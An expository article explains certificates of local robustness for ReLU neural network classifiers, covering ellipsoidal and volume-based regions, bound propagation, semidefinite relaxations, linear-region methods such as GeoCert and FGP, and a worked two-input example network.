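# Ellipsoidal and volume-based certificates of local robustness for neural networks

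## What is a local robustness certificate, and where do ellipsoids and volumes enter?

A local robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network classifier makes the same prediction at every point in some region around a given input. It is local because the proof covers only that region, so a certificate for one photograph doesn't apply to photographs outside it. The certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct, since a network can assign the same wrong label to every point in a region around an image of a stop sign.

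Researchers became interested in such proofs because testing had failed to show which defences were robust. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes an "arms race" in which researchers kept proposing defences against manipulated inputs and others broke them with stronger attacks. When an attack fails, the reason may be that the attack is weak. A proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, so no later attack inside that region can succeed.

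Most certificates cover a region that extends equally far in every direction, or equally far along every coordinate. But a network usually tolerates larger perturbations in some directions than in others. An ellipsoid can be longer in those directions, so it can match the network's tolerance more closely. Volume then offers a way to compare certified regions of different shapes. Ellipsoids are also used separately on the output side, where a single ellipsoid can enclose the network's outputs for very many inputs.

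### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes a vector x of n numbers, such as pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In the networks that matter most here, each hidden layer computes z = Wx + b, where W and b are the weights and biases learned in training, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every coordinate. The value z that enters a unit is called its preactivation. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and outputs the scores f(x).

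The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If the network predicts class i at the original input, then

margin(x) = fᵢ(x) − max over j ≠ i of fⱼ(x),

and the prediction is unchanged while this number stays positive. Certification is therefore a minimisation problem. Anderson and colleagues write it as finding the lowest value of cᵀf(x) over the allowed inputs, where the vector c has +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. There is one such problem for each wrong class, so a ten-class dataset gives nine per image. A minimum of exactly zero means a tie. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, rule ties out by demanding that the margin be at least some small positive constant.

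An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that changes the network's prediction. In the best-known example, adding faint noise to a picture of a panda makes the network label it a gibbon. Attackers usually find such changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and then moves the result back into the set of allowed inputs.

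Which changes count as small depends on the norm, the chosen measure of length. Under the ℓ₂ norm, ordinary Euclidean length, the inputs within ρ of the original form a round ball. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest change to any coordinate, they form a box in which each coordinate can move independently by up to ρ. In high dimensions, the box extends much farther than the ball. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that a corner of the box lies √n · ρ from the centre. For a 784-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, that is 28 times the radius of the ball that fits inside the box.

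*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states the property to prove in its usual form: for a given norm and radius ε, every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε has the same highest-scoring class as x. A certified region is any set of inputs around x on which the highest-scoring class has been proved to stay the same.

Sometimes the region is fixed in advance, and the task is to determine whether the label can be proved constant on it. Liu and colleagues instead look for the largest neighbourhood of x on which the label is constant. If only balls centred at x are allowed, this means finding the distance from x to the nearest point where the label changes. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this distance the pointwise robustness. Algorithms that compute it exactly may need exponential time, while faster ones give a radius that is guaranteed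 to be safe but may be far too small.

### A network small enough to draw

Consider a network with two inputs and a single output,

g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4.

A network with four hidden ReLU units can compute g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4, the margin of class A over class B, the only other class. The hidden units compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the output layer gets g by subtracting the first two from 1 with weight 1 and the last two with weight 1/4. At the origin g equals 1, so the network predicts A, and the prediction stays A as long as g is positive.

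The safe inputs, those with |x₁| + |x₂|/4 < 1, fill a rhombus with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±4) and area 8. The side in the first quadrant lies on the line x₁ + x₂/4 = 1, which is 1/√(1 + 1/16) = 4/√17, or about 0.970, from the origin. By symmetry, the other three sides are at the same distance. The largest Euclidean ball centered at the origin that fits in the rhombus therefore has radius 4/√17, and it touches the first-quadrant side at (16/17, 4/17). The margin is zero at the touching points, so strictly speaking the prediction is stable on every smaller ball.

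That ball has an area of about 2.96, which is 37 per cent of the rhombus. The input (0, 3.9), for instance, is safe with a margin of 0.025, though it lies at four times the ball's radius. The ball is a valid certificate, but it has to stop at the nearest unsafe input, which here is reached almost entirely by changing x₁. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, criticise norm balls in general on the same grounds, since the closest adversarial input fixes the radius and the result is uninformative about every other direction.

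Squares waste space in the same way. The largest square centred at the origin has half-width 0.8 and area 2.56. If the two half-widths may differ, the largest rectangle has half-widths 0.5 and 2 and area 4. Liu and colleagues propose the same change for real networks. They replace squares with rectangles under the ℓ∞ norm and circles with ellipses under ℓ₂, and maximise the volume.

### Ellipsoids, their volume and their lowest point

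An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and half its width along each of these is a semi-axis. The usual definition, as in *Ellipsoidal Calculus*, needs a centre q and a shape matrix Q:

E(q, Q) = { x : (x − q)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − q) ≤ 1 }.

Q is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues. Its eigenvectors point along the ellipsoid's axes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the lengths of the semi-axes. A ball of radius r has Q = r²I, where I is the identity matrix. When Q is diagonal, the ellipsoid is aligned with the coordinate axes, and one number per coordinate describes its shape. A colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so a full shape matrix has about 4.7 million free entries, while a diagonal one has 3,072. Eiras and colleagues prove their results for general matrices, then restrict themselves to diagonal ones for efficiency.

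The lecture slides *Convex sets* give an equivalent description: an ellipsoid is the set of points q + Au, where u runs over the unit ball. Taking A to be the square root of Q gives the same set as before. A linear map multiplies every volume by the absolute value of its determinant, so the volume formula follows at once:

vol E(q, Q) = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1) · √(det Q).

The fraction is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions (Γ extends the factorial to non-integers), and √(det Q) is the product of the semi-axes. In two dimensions the formula reduces to π times that product.

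Raw volumes are awkward to report when n runs into the thousands. Eiras and colleagues, who certify ellipsoids by randomized smoothing (averaging a classifier's predictions under random input noise), therefore use a proxy radius, the radius of the ball with the same volume. It is the geometric mean of the semi-axes:

proxy radius = (product of the semi-axes)^(1/n) = (det Q)^(1/(2n)).

Because the proxy radius is an n-th root, a small change in it can mean a huge change in volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a proxy radius 1 per cent larger means a volume about 19 trillion times larger. An ellipsoid with semi-axis 1 along half of its coordinates and 4 along the rest has a proxy radius of 2, yet its volume is 2ⁿ times that of the largest ball inside it. Volume ratios in high dimensions can be huge whether or not the extra space matters.

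The other formula that nearly every ellipsoidal certificate relies on gives the minimum of a linear function. For any vector c,

min over x in E(q, Q) of cᵀx = cᵀq − √(cᵀQc).

To see why, write x = q + Q^(1/2)u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1. Then cᵀx equals cᵀq plus the inner product of Q^(1/2)c with u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that inner product is at least −‖Q^(1/2)c‖₂ = −√(cᵀQc), with equality when u is the unit vector pointing opposite to Q^(1/2)c. So the minimum is the value at the centre, cᵀq, minus a penalty of √(cᵀQc). As a function of c, this penalty is the dual of the norm √(δᵀQ⁻¹δ) that defines the ellipsoid. Other shapes follow the same rule with other dual norms. For a ball of radius r the penalty is r‖c‖₂, and for a box of half-width r it is r times the sum of the absolute values of c's entries.

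In the example, g is the smallest of the four affine functions 1 ± x₁ ± x₂/4, one for each choice of signs. Its minimum over an ellipse is therefore the smallest of four linear minima. For an axis-aligned ellipse at the origin with semi-axes a and b, all four are equal, and the lowest margin is 1 − √(a² + b²/16). Setting a = b = r recovers the ball of radius 4/√17. With a = 0.6 and b = 3 the lowest margin is about 0.04, so this ellipse lies inside the safe set. Its area is 5.65 and its proxy radius 1.34, against 2.96 and 0.970 for the ball. (The largest ellipse in the rhombus does better again and fills about 79 per cent of it.)

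The ellipse has the larger area, but neither region contains the other, since the input (0.9, 0) is only in the ball and (0, 2.9) is only in the ellipse. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another only if its region strictly contains the other's, so by their standard neither is superior. Ranking by volume still favors the ellipse. Whether that ranking is appropriate depends on which perturbations are likely to occur, which can't be determined from the shapes of the regions.

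### Inside the safe inputs, or around the outputs

An ellipsoid can prove stability at either a network's input or its output, with the containment running in opposite directions in the two cases. An inner region is a set of inputs that lies inside the set of safe inputs, so every perturbed input in it keeps the original label. The ellipse with semi-axes 0.6 and 3 is an inner region of the rhombus.

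An outer enclosure contains every value that a layer, or the output, can take for the allowed inputs. It is calculated from those inputs and may also contain values that none of them produces. If every point in an enclosure of the output has a positive margin, so does every reachable output. Anderson and colleagues picture the safe scores as a half-space, everything on one side of the plane where classes i and j tie. When the enclosure is an ellipsoid E(q, Q), the formula for linear minima gives the smallest margin against each wrong class, cᵀq − √(cᵀQc), and the check succeeds if all of these are positive.

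Reversing either containment invalidates the proof. An ellipsoid drawn around the safe inputs generally contains unsafe ones too, and an ellipsoid fitted inside the reachable outputs could miss the outputs with the wrong label.

Finding a tight ellipsoid around a set is an optimisation problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Geometric problems*, write the ellipsoid as the points v with ‖Av + b‖₂ ≤ 1, so its volume is proportional to det A⁻¹. They then minimise log det A⁻¹ subject to every point of the set satisfying the inequality. The problem is convex, which normally makes it tractable, but for a general set even checking the constraint can be hard. The outputs of a neural network form such a set, so practical methods replace it with a larger, simpler one.

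*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) illustrates the enclosure on the first MNIST test image, a 7, for a network whose output solves a fixed-point equation. For perturbations of up to 0.1 in the ℓ₂ norm, the ellipse around the outputs lies entirely on the safe side of the line where the two scores tie, so the image is certified. For the same bound in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows far more inputs, the line crosses the ellipse, so the image is not certified.

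A certificate can also start from a safe ball in the space of scores and use it to find a safe ball of inputs. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that the winning class stays the same within a ball of radius margin/√2 around f(x). The √2 appears because the shortest path to a tie lowers one score and raises the other by half the margin each. If outputs move at most L times as far as inputs do (L is the Lipschitz constant), then no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2 · L) changes the label. In the example, g is already a difference of scores, so the √2 drops out. Its steepest slope is √17/4, and dividing the margin of 1 by that slope gives 4/√17, the exact radius of the largest ball. For deep networks, the available estimates of L tend to be too high, so the certified radius is correspondingly small.

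### What a failed proof means

In the example, the lowest margin in the box |x₁| ≤ 0.5, |x₂| ≤ 0.5 is 1 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the prediction is stable there. Bound propagation tries to prove this by carrying guaranteed bounds through the network layer by layer. The crudest version keeps only the fact that each of the four hidden ReLU units outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. In the worst combination all four output 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = −0.25. The proof fails because the outer enclosure, though correct, is too large. It includes points where ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) are both positive, which no input can produce.

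The same thing happens on real networks, and on a large scale. Chiu and colleagues ran several verifiers on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, using 200 test images and ℓ₂ perturbations of up to 8/255. α-CROWN, an established bound-propagation verifier, certified 2.5 per cent of the images. The team's own method, which tracks how the neurons' values constrain one another, certified 63.5 per cent, so at least 122 of the images that α-CROWN could not certify were provably stable. PGD attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 72.5 per cent, which left 18 images with neither a proof nor a successful attack. The gap between the two verifiers is so large partly because the team had retrained the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, and partly because α-CROWN builds its relaxations for boxes and so performs badly when the true region is a ball. But even where the gap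 is smaller, a failed proof does not show that a prediction is fragile. Proving that takes a counterexample, which is an input in the region that the network labels differently.

### Semidefinite programs, soundness and completeness

Many of the tighter methods compute their bounds with a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints, and the requirement that a matrix variable have no negative eigenvalue. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and d and off-diagonal entry b, this requirement means that a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and ad ≥ b². The shape matrix of an ellipsoid must satisfy a condition of this type, so a search over ellipsoids naturally involves semidefinite constraints. SDPs also arise from ReLU units, because x = max(0, z) holds exactly when x ≥ 0, x − z ≥ 0 and x(x − z) = 0, and the product in the last condition makes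 the problem hard. An SDP relaxation replaces each product of variables with a new variable, arranges these in a matrix, and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalue. Every genuine input still corresponds to an allowed matrix, but some allowed matrices correspond to no input. The minimum over this larger set cannot exceed the true minimum, so it is a safe lower bound on the margin. Running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of conventional SDP methods at about 10,000 neurons.

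A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it settles every claim given enough time. The layer-by-layer calculation for g is sound because its bounds are always valid, but it is incomplete because those bounds don't settle the claim on the box of half-width 0.5. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Exact solvers avoid this state, but their running time can grow exponentially because exact verification is NP-hard.

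Even when a verification method is proven sound, a program that implements it can have bugs. These bugs are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer on difficult instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark built to expose them. Every instance in the benchmark has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports one of these networks as safe probably has a bug. Some of the counterexamples were planted where standard attacks have trouble finding them.

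Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard from 2020 that exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims. It addresses the problem by checking certificates inside a proof assistant, against a definition of the network that specifies which arithmetic it uses. A certificate whose lowest margin is 0.04 tolerates a little rounding error, but volume maximisation tends to expand the region until the margin is almost zero, which leaves much less room for error.

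## How large a region can be certified from the linear pieces of a ReLU network?

A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes and computes a single affine function on each. Inside one polytope, a short formula gives the distance to the nearest change of label. But the polytope around an ordinary image is usually tiny, so a method can certify a large region only if it covers many polytopes. This is possible for balls, though the amount of computation grows with the number of polytopes. Ellipsoids are harder because the optimization program that finds the largest one works only inside a convex set.

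### The piece around an input

As an input x passes through the network, each hidden unit is either on, with a positive preactivation, or off. The list of these states is the activation pattern of x. Let Σₗ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For any input y with the same pattern as x, applying the ReLU to layer l amounts to multiplying by Σₗ. A network with one hidden layer then reduces to

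f(y) = W₂Σ₁(W₁y + b₁) + b₂,

which is affine in y because Σ₁ is constant. Deeper networks reduce in the same way, one layer at a time, and the weights that act on y at layer l are the product

Vₗ = Wₗ Σₗ₋₁ Wₗ₋₁ ⋯ Σ₁ W₁.

The same matrices describe the set of inputs that share the pattern. For these inputs, the preactivation of hidden unit k is an affine function vₖᵀy + βₖ, where vₖ is a row of one of the Vₗ. The unit keeps its state as long as its preactivation keeps its sign, so it contributes one linear inequality, vₖᵀy + βₖ ≥ 0 if it is on and ≤ 0 if it is off. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, obtain the whole description from a single forward pass. The network may compute the same affine function on a larger set, because a neighbouring pattern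 can produce the same function, as Singla and Feizi (2019) note in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*.

At the input (0.2, 0.4) in the example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4, the units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) are on and the other two are off. The four inequalities reduce to x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, so the piece is the first quadrant, where g(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂/4.

### The smaller of two distances

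Within a piece, the prediction changes only where two affine scores tie, and each tie is a hyperplane. Croce and colleagues compute the distance from x to the nearest side of the piece and the distance to the nearest tie. If the network predicts class i and wⱼ is the gradient of the score of class j on this piece, these are

distance to the boundary = min over k of |vₖᵀx + βₖ| / ‖vₖ‖₂,

distance to a tie = min over j ≠ i of (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂.

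For perturbations in another norm, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean norm in the denominators. The certified radius is the smaller of two distances, one to the boundary of the linear piece and the other to the nearest tie between the predicted class and another class. If the boundary is nearer, the prediction is stable because the ball stays within the piece and contains no tie, but the true radius may be much larger. If the tie is nearer, the radius is exact because the closest point on the tie lies inside the piece, where the affine formula is correct.

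The point (0.2, 0.4) is 0.2 and 0.4 away from the sides of the quadrant. The margin there is 0.7 and its gradient has length √17/4, so the line where the margin would reach zero is 0.7 · 4/√17, or about 0.679, away. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.2. It is limited by the line x₁ = 0, where the slope of g changes but the prediction does not.

The same waste occurs in real networks. Croce and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units in the ordinary way and measured the share of test images that were nearer to a tie than to a side of the piece, which makes the Euclidean radius exact. The share was 0.02 per cent on MNIST, 0.37 per cent on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.12 per cent on German traffic signs. They then added a penalty to the training objective that pushes the sides of the piece and the ties away from each training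 image. The shares rose to 0.20 per cent, 11.22 per cent and more than 99 per cent, while the test error changed by at most about one percentage point. For a convolutional network, the same training produced no exact radii on MNIST or the traffic signs.

The single-piece radii on the specially trained MNIST network averaged 0.22, and examining up to five neighbouring pieces raised the average to 0.29. A convex relaxation by Wong and Kolter, which isn't limited to one piece, certified 0.69 on the same network, and the attacks needed perturbations of 1.69. On the traffic signs, the single-piece bound, the relaxation and the attacks all averaged 0.69, so a better certificate could not have raised the average.

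The size of the linear pieces also affects how much other methods can certify. When training penalised only the distance to the decision boundary, the relaxation certified a radius of 0.35 on MNIST instead of 0.69, although attacks needed a perturbation of 1.69 against both networks.

Exact radii are also useful for testing attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses numerical optimisation to search for the shortest successful perturbation. On the traffic-sign network, the perturbation it found was at least 10 per cent too long for 18.5 per cent of the test images, so an evaluation based on that attack would have overstated the robustness of those predictions. The attack also took 16,327 seconds, while the certificates took 1,701.

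The Simplex certificate of Singla and Feizi is the same minimum of two distances, restricted to the Euclidean norm. Their contribution is mainly computational. Their program carries the product of weights forward with the input and collects the inequalities on the way, whereas a naive program would compute one gradient for every hidden unit. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 units, it took 0.039 seconds per image, against 12.7 for Fast-Lin, a bound-propagation method. That is more than 300 times faster, but Singla and Feizi copied the competitors' times from the original papers, so part of the difference may be due to hardware. They compared only run times with those methods, not radii. Croce and colleagues found that single-piece radii are well below those of a relaxation on most networks, so the faster method probably certifies considerably smaller radii.

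### Crossing from piece to piece

To certify more than 0.2 in the example, a method has to continue past the line x₁ = 0. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* does this with an algorithm called GeoCert, which finds the largest ball centred at x inside the union of all the pieces with the same label.

The linear pieces of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex, which means that two pieces that touch do so along a complete face of both. Tiles in a square grid fit together this way, but bricks in a staggered wall do not. A unit in the first layer cuts the whole input space along one hyperplane. A unit in the second layer cuts each resulting piece along a different hyperplane, but the cuts on the two sides of a shared face meet there because the network is continuous. Every further layer subdivides the pieces in the same way. The boundary of the safe set therefore has at most as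 many facets (flat sides) as the pieces have inequalities in total, and the distance to each facet is the solution of a small convex program. Checking every part of the boundary would be infeasible for an arbitrary union of polytopes. The paper constructs k slabs in n dimensions, each with only two inequalities, whose union has a boundary with on the order of k^(n−1) convex parts.

GeoCert avoids computing most of these distances by working outwards from x. It starts with the piece that contains x, computes the distance from x to each of its facets, and puts the facets in a priority queue, which returns the nearest one first. It then removes the nearest facet from the queue. If another piece with the same label lies behind that facet, GeoCert adds the new piece's facets to the queue and repeats. If the facet is part of the decision boundary, the search ends, and the distance to that facet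 is the exact radius.

From (0.2, 0.4), the queue initially holds the line x₁ = 0 at distance 0.2, the line x₂ = 0 at 0.4, and the decision boundary at 0.679. GeoCert first crosses x₁ = 0 into the second quadrant. The nearest point on that quadrant's lower side is the origin, 0.447 away, and its decision facet is 1.067 away. GeoCert then crosses x₂ = 0 into the fourth quadrant and reaches the third at distance 0.447. The nearest remaining facet is the original decision boundary, so the true radius is 0.679, more than three times the single-piece certificate.

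The distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.447 and 0.679 are all lower bounds, so a user can stop the search at any time and keep the latest one. The straight line from x to any unsafe input must leave the explored pieces through a facet in the queue, so the input is at least as far away as the nearest facet in the queue. Crossing a facet enlarges the explored set, so the bound never falls. When a decision facet reaches the front of the queue, its nearest point is an actual tie, so the distance to it is both a lower and an upper bound.

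Ordered by distance alone, the search has to visit every piece that intersects the final ball. A Lipschitz bound L on the margin g can reduce this number, since every safe point y is at least g(y)/L from any tie. GeoCert can therefore order the facets by the smallest value on each of

φ(y) = ‖x − y‖ + g(y)/L,

taking the minimum over the wrong classes when there are several. Moving away from x in a straight line raises the first term by the distance travelled and lowers the second by at most as much, so φ never decreases along the way. At a tie the second term is zero and φ is the plain distance. The argument for the lower bound therefore still holds, and the search now starts from the Lipschitz certificate g(x)/L instead of from zero.

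In the example, the exact constant is L = √17/4. The facets x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 then have values of 1.067 and 0.894, both above the decision facet's 0.679, so the decision facet comes first and GeoCert finishes without leaving the first quadrant. With the looser bound L = 2, the value for x₁ = 0 drops to 0.648, and the search has to cross that line before it can stop. If an attack has already found a counterexample at distance U, GeoCert can also ignore every hidden unit whose state is constant within U of x, because such a unit contributes no facet there.

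The networks in the experiments were very small. On an MNIST network with 70 hidden units that distinguishes ones from sevens, the exact Euclidean radius averaged 1.555 over 128 images, and GeoCert took 4.8 seconds per image. Fast-Lip, a fast Lipschitz-based method, certified a radius of 1.289 in 0.01 seconds. Mixed-integer programming (MIP), which represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1, found the same exact radius as GeoCert in 4.0 seconds. On a 40-unit network, MIP took 5.8 seconds and GeoCert took 21.9. On both networks, Fast-Lip certified about 71 per cent of the exact radius for ℓ∞ perturbations, compared with about 82 per cent for Euclidean ones.

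GeoCert's advantage is the bound it provides when stopped early. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither of the exact methods, GeoCert and MIP, finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had improved the Fast-Lip bound by 3 to 28 per cent for the five images the paper lists, and its bound was higher than MIP's for all five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIP, which tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and so could not report a value such as 1.6.

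### Hyperplanes instead of facets

GeoCert spends most of its time computing distances to facets, since each one requires a quadratic program for the Euclidean norm. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) replaces each facet with the hyperplane that contains it. The distance to a hyperplane takes one dot product and one division, and a GPU can compute it for many units at once.

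Their algorithm, FGP, checks whether the label is constant within a fixed radius ε of x. It explores outwards as GeoCert does and enters every neighbouring piece whose dividing hyperplane is less than ε from x. A hyperplane is never farther away than the facet it contains, so FGP misses no piece that the ball touches, though it may visit some that the ball does not touch. If the hyperplane of a decision boundary comes within ε, FGP runs the network at the point on it nearest to x. If the label there differs from the label at x, that point is a counterexample. Otherwise FGP returns "unknown", because the actual boundary may be farther away than the hyperplane and lie outside the ball.

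This can't happen in the rhombus, because the line through each side stays outside the safe set. It takes a safe set with dents, such as that of

h(x) = 1 − min(|x₁|, |x₂|),

which a network with two hidden layers can compute. The margin h is positive when |x₁| < 1 or |x₂| < 1, so the safe inputs form a cross. On the piece around (0.5, 0.2), h equals 1 − x₂, and the line x₂ = 1 is 0.8 away. But the nearest point on that line is (0.5, 1), where h is 0.5 and the label has not changed. The nearest unsafe input is the corner (1, 1), at distance 0.943. For ε = 0.9 the prediction is therefore stable, and FGP returns "unknown".

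In practice this is rare. Fromherz and colleagues tested 100 images per network with ε = 0.25 in the Euclidean norm and a limit of two minutes per image. They trained the MNIST networks on attacked images and the Fashion-MNIST networks with the penalty of Croce and colleagues. The table gives the number of images certified as stable and the median time.

| Network | FGP | GeoCert | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
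| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 87 in 0.012 s | 82 in 11.0 s | 58 in 97.0 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 79 in 0.17 s | 49 in 78.9 s | 0, over 120 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 44 in 7.4 s | 10, over 120 s | 0, over 120 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 54 in 6.7 s | 16, over 120 s | 0, over 120 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | 81 in 0.025 s | 45 in 54.9 s | 0, over 120 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 86 in 0.057 s | 42, over 120 s | 0, over 120 s |

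FGP answered "unknown" for between three and seven images on each of these networks. Its main limit is the number of pieces. It timed out on 37 images for a network with nine layers of 20 units, but on none for a network with 2,000 hidden units, because special training had moved the sides of the pieces away from the data. Network size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether this kind of search will finish.

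But training for verifiability can greatly reduce accuracy. Fromherz and colleagues also certified 86 of 100 predictions of a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, in a median time of 0.058 seconds, but only 27 of those predictions were both stable and correct.

A variant of FGP keeps the hyperplanes in order of distance and reports a lower bound on the radius, as GeoCert does. On a Fashion-MNIST network with three layers of 1,000 units, its lower bound averaged 0.083 after a minute per image. FastLin's averaged 0.021 but took less than two seconds. Both bounds are much smaller than the radii above 1.5 that GeoCert computed on its 70-unit network, though the tasks and training differ as well as the network size.

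### The largest ellipsoid in a polytope

All of these methods certify balls. To fit an ellipsoid into a polytope, write the polytope as the points that satisfy aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ for every i, and the ellipsoid as the points Bu + d with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, where B is symmetric with positive eigenvalues and d is the centre. The largest value of aᵢᵀ(Bu + d) over the ellipsoid is ‖Baᵢ‖₂ + aᵢᵀd, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gives the minimum of a linear function. The ellipsoid lies in the polytope exactly when none of these values exceeds its bound. Its volume is proportional to det B, so the largest ellipsoid solves

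maximise log det B subject to ‖Baᵢ‖₂ + aᵢᵀd ≤ bᵢ for every i.

The objective is concave and each constraint is convex in B and d together, so this is a convex program and every local optimum is global. Setting B = tI and fixing d = x gives back the ball, with t equal to the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢᵀx)/‖aᵢ‖₂. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* fits a ball into a single polytope this way, and the two distances in the single-piece certificate come from the same calculation. The ellipsoid takes far more computation, since the solver must optimize every entry of B subject to one constraint for each hidden unit and each wrong class. Restricting B to diagonal matrices reduces the computation here too.

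Fritz John's 1948 theorem limits how poorly the largest-volume ellipsoid inside a bounded convex set can fit that set. In n dimensions, stretching the ellipsoid by a factor of n about its centre makes it contain the whole set. If the set is symmetric about its centre, a factor of √n is enough.

The rhombus has this symmetry, and its largest inscribed ellipse is centred at the origin and aligned with the axes. For semi-axes a and b, each of the four constraints becomes √(a² + b²/16) ≤ 1. The area is proportional to ab, which is largest when the two terms under the root are equal, giving a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and b = 4/√2 ≈ 2.828. Stretching this ellipse by √2 gives semi-axes of 1 and 4. The stretched ellipse passes through all four corners, so John's bound is exact here. The bound guarantees much less in high dimensions. A piece of an MNIST network generally has no symmetry, so the stretching factor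 is 784, and the ellipsoid is guaranteed to fill only 784⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the piece's volume.

John's theorem also assumes that the program may choose the centre, so the ellipse it finds may not contain the input. The safe part of the first quadrant is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4). Its largest ellipse has its centre at (1/3, 4/3) and doesn't contain (0.2, 0.4), so it can't certify that input. Fixing the centre at (0.2, 0.4) gives semi-axes of 0.2 and 0.4. This ellipse extends farther in the x₂ direction than the ball of radius 0.2, but the line x₁ = 0 still limits it in the x₁ direction. If the program uses the four sides of the rhombus instead of the triangle's three, the best ellipse around (0.2, 0.4) is slightly tilted and has semi-axes of about 0.55 and 2.28.

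### Why the program fails on a union of pieces

The program could use the whole rhombus because the rhombus is convex. Its sides are decision boundaries from four different pieces, and each of the four inequalities holds throughout the safe set. In general, an inequality from one piece need not hold at safe points in another. In the cross-shaped safe set of h, some pieces have the decision boundary |x₁| = 1 and others |x₂| = 1. Imposing both corresponding inequalities everywhere would be sound, but it would confine the ellipse to the central square. The largest circle in that square has radius 1, although every circle centered at the origin with radius below √2 is safe.

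The correct constraint requires every point of the ellipsoid to satisfy the inequalities of at least one safe piece. The piece can differ from point to point, which makes the problem nonconvex. Suppose the inputs to h lie between −4 and 4. An ellipse at the origin with semi-axes 1 and 4 fits in the cross along one arm, and one with semi-axes 4 and 1 fits along the other. In a convex program, the average of two valid solutions is also valid. Here, averaging the semi-axes gives a circle of radius 2.5, which contains the unsafe input (1.5, 1.5). A solver that improves its answer step by step can therefore end up in one arm without checking whether a larger ellipse fits in the other.

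Choosing the ellipsoid's shape is hard, but the problem remains tractable if the shape matrix Q is fixed and only the scale is unknown. The substitution y = x + Q^(1/2)u then turns the ellipsoid into a ball and changes the first-layer weights from W₁ to W₁Q^(1/2). The result is still a ReLU network, so GeoCert can find the largest safe ellipsoid of that shape exactly.

Another option is to choose, for each convex part of the unsafe set, a half-space that excludes it. The intersection of these half-spaces is convex and safe, so the program works inside it, but the answer depends on which half-spaces are chosen. Cutting off the four unsafe corners of the cross along diagonal lines such as x₁ + x₂ = 2 gives a circle of radius √2, while cutting them off along x₁ = ±1 gives the ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 4, which has twice the area.

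### How many pieces a computer can list

A complete list of the pieces would let one examine the safe set directly instead of exploring it from a single input, and making such a list has become practical for networks with few inputs. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists the pieces to prove that control systems are stable, a task that also requires checking a condition on every piece. Its program first finds the pieces that the first layer creates, then subdivides each one with the units of the next layer. Each piece can be subdivided independently, so many processor cores can work at the same time. When the program crosses a facet, it switches every unit whose hyperplane contains that facet. The example network g needs this because crossing x₁ = 0 turns one unit off and another on.

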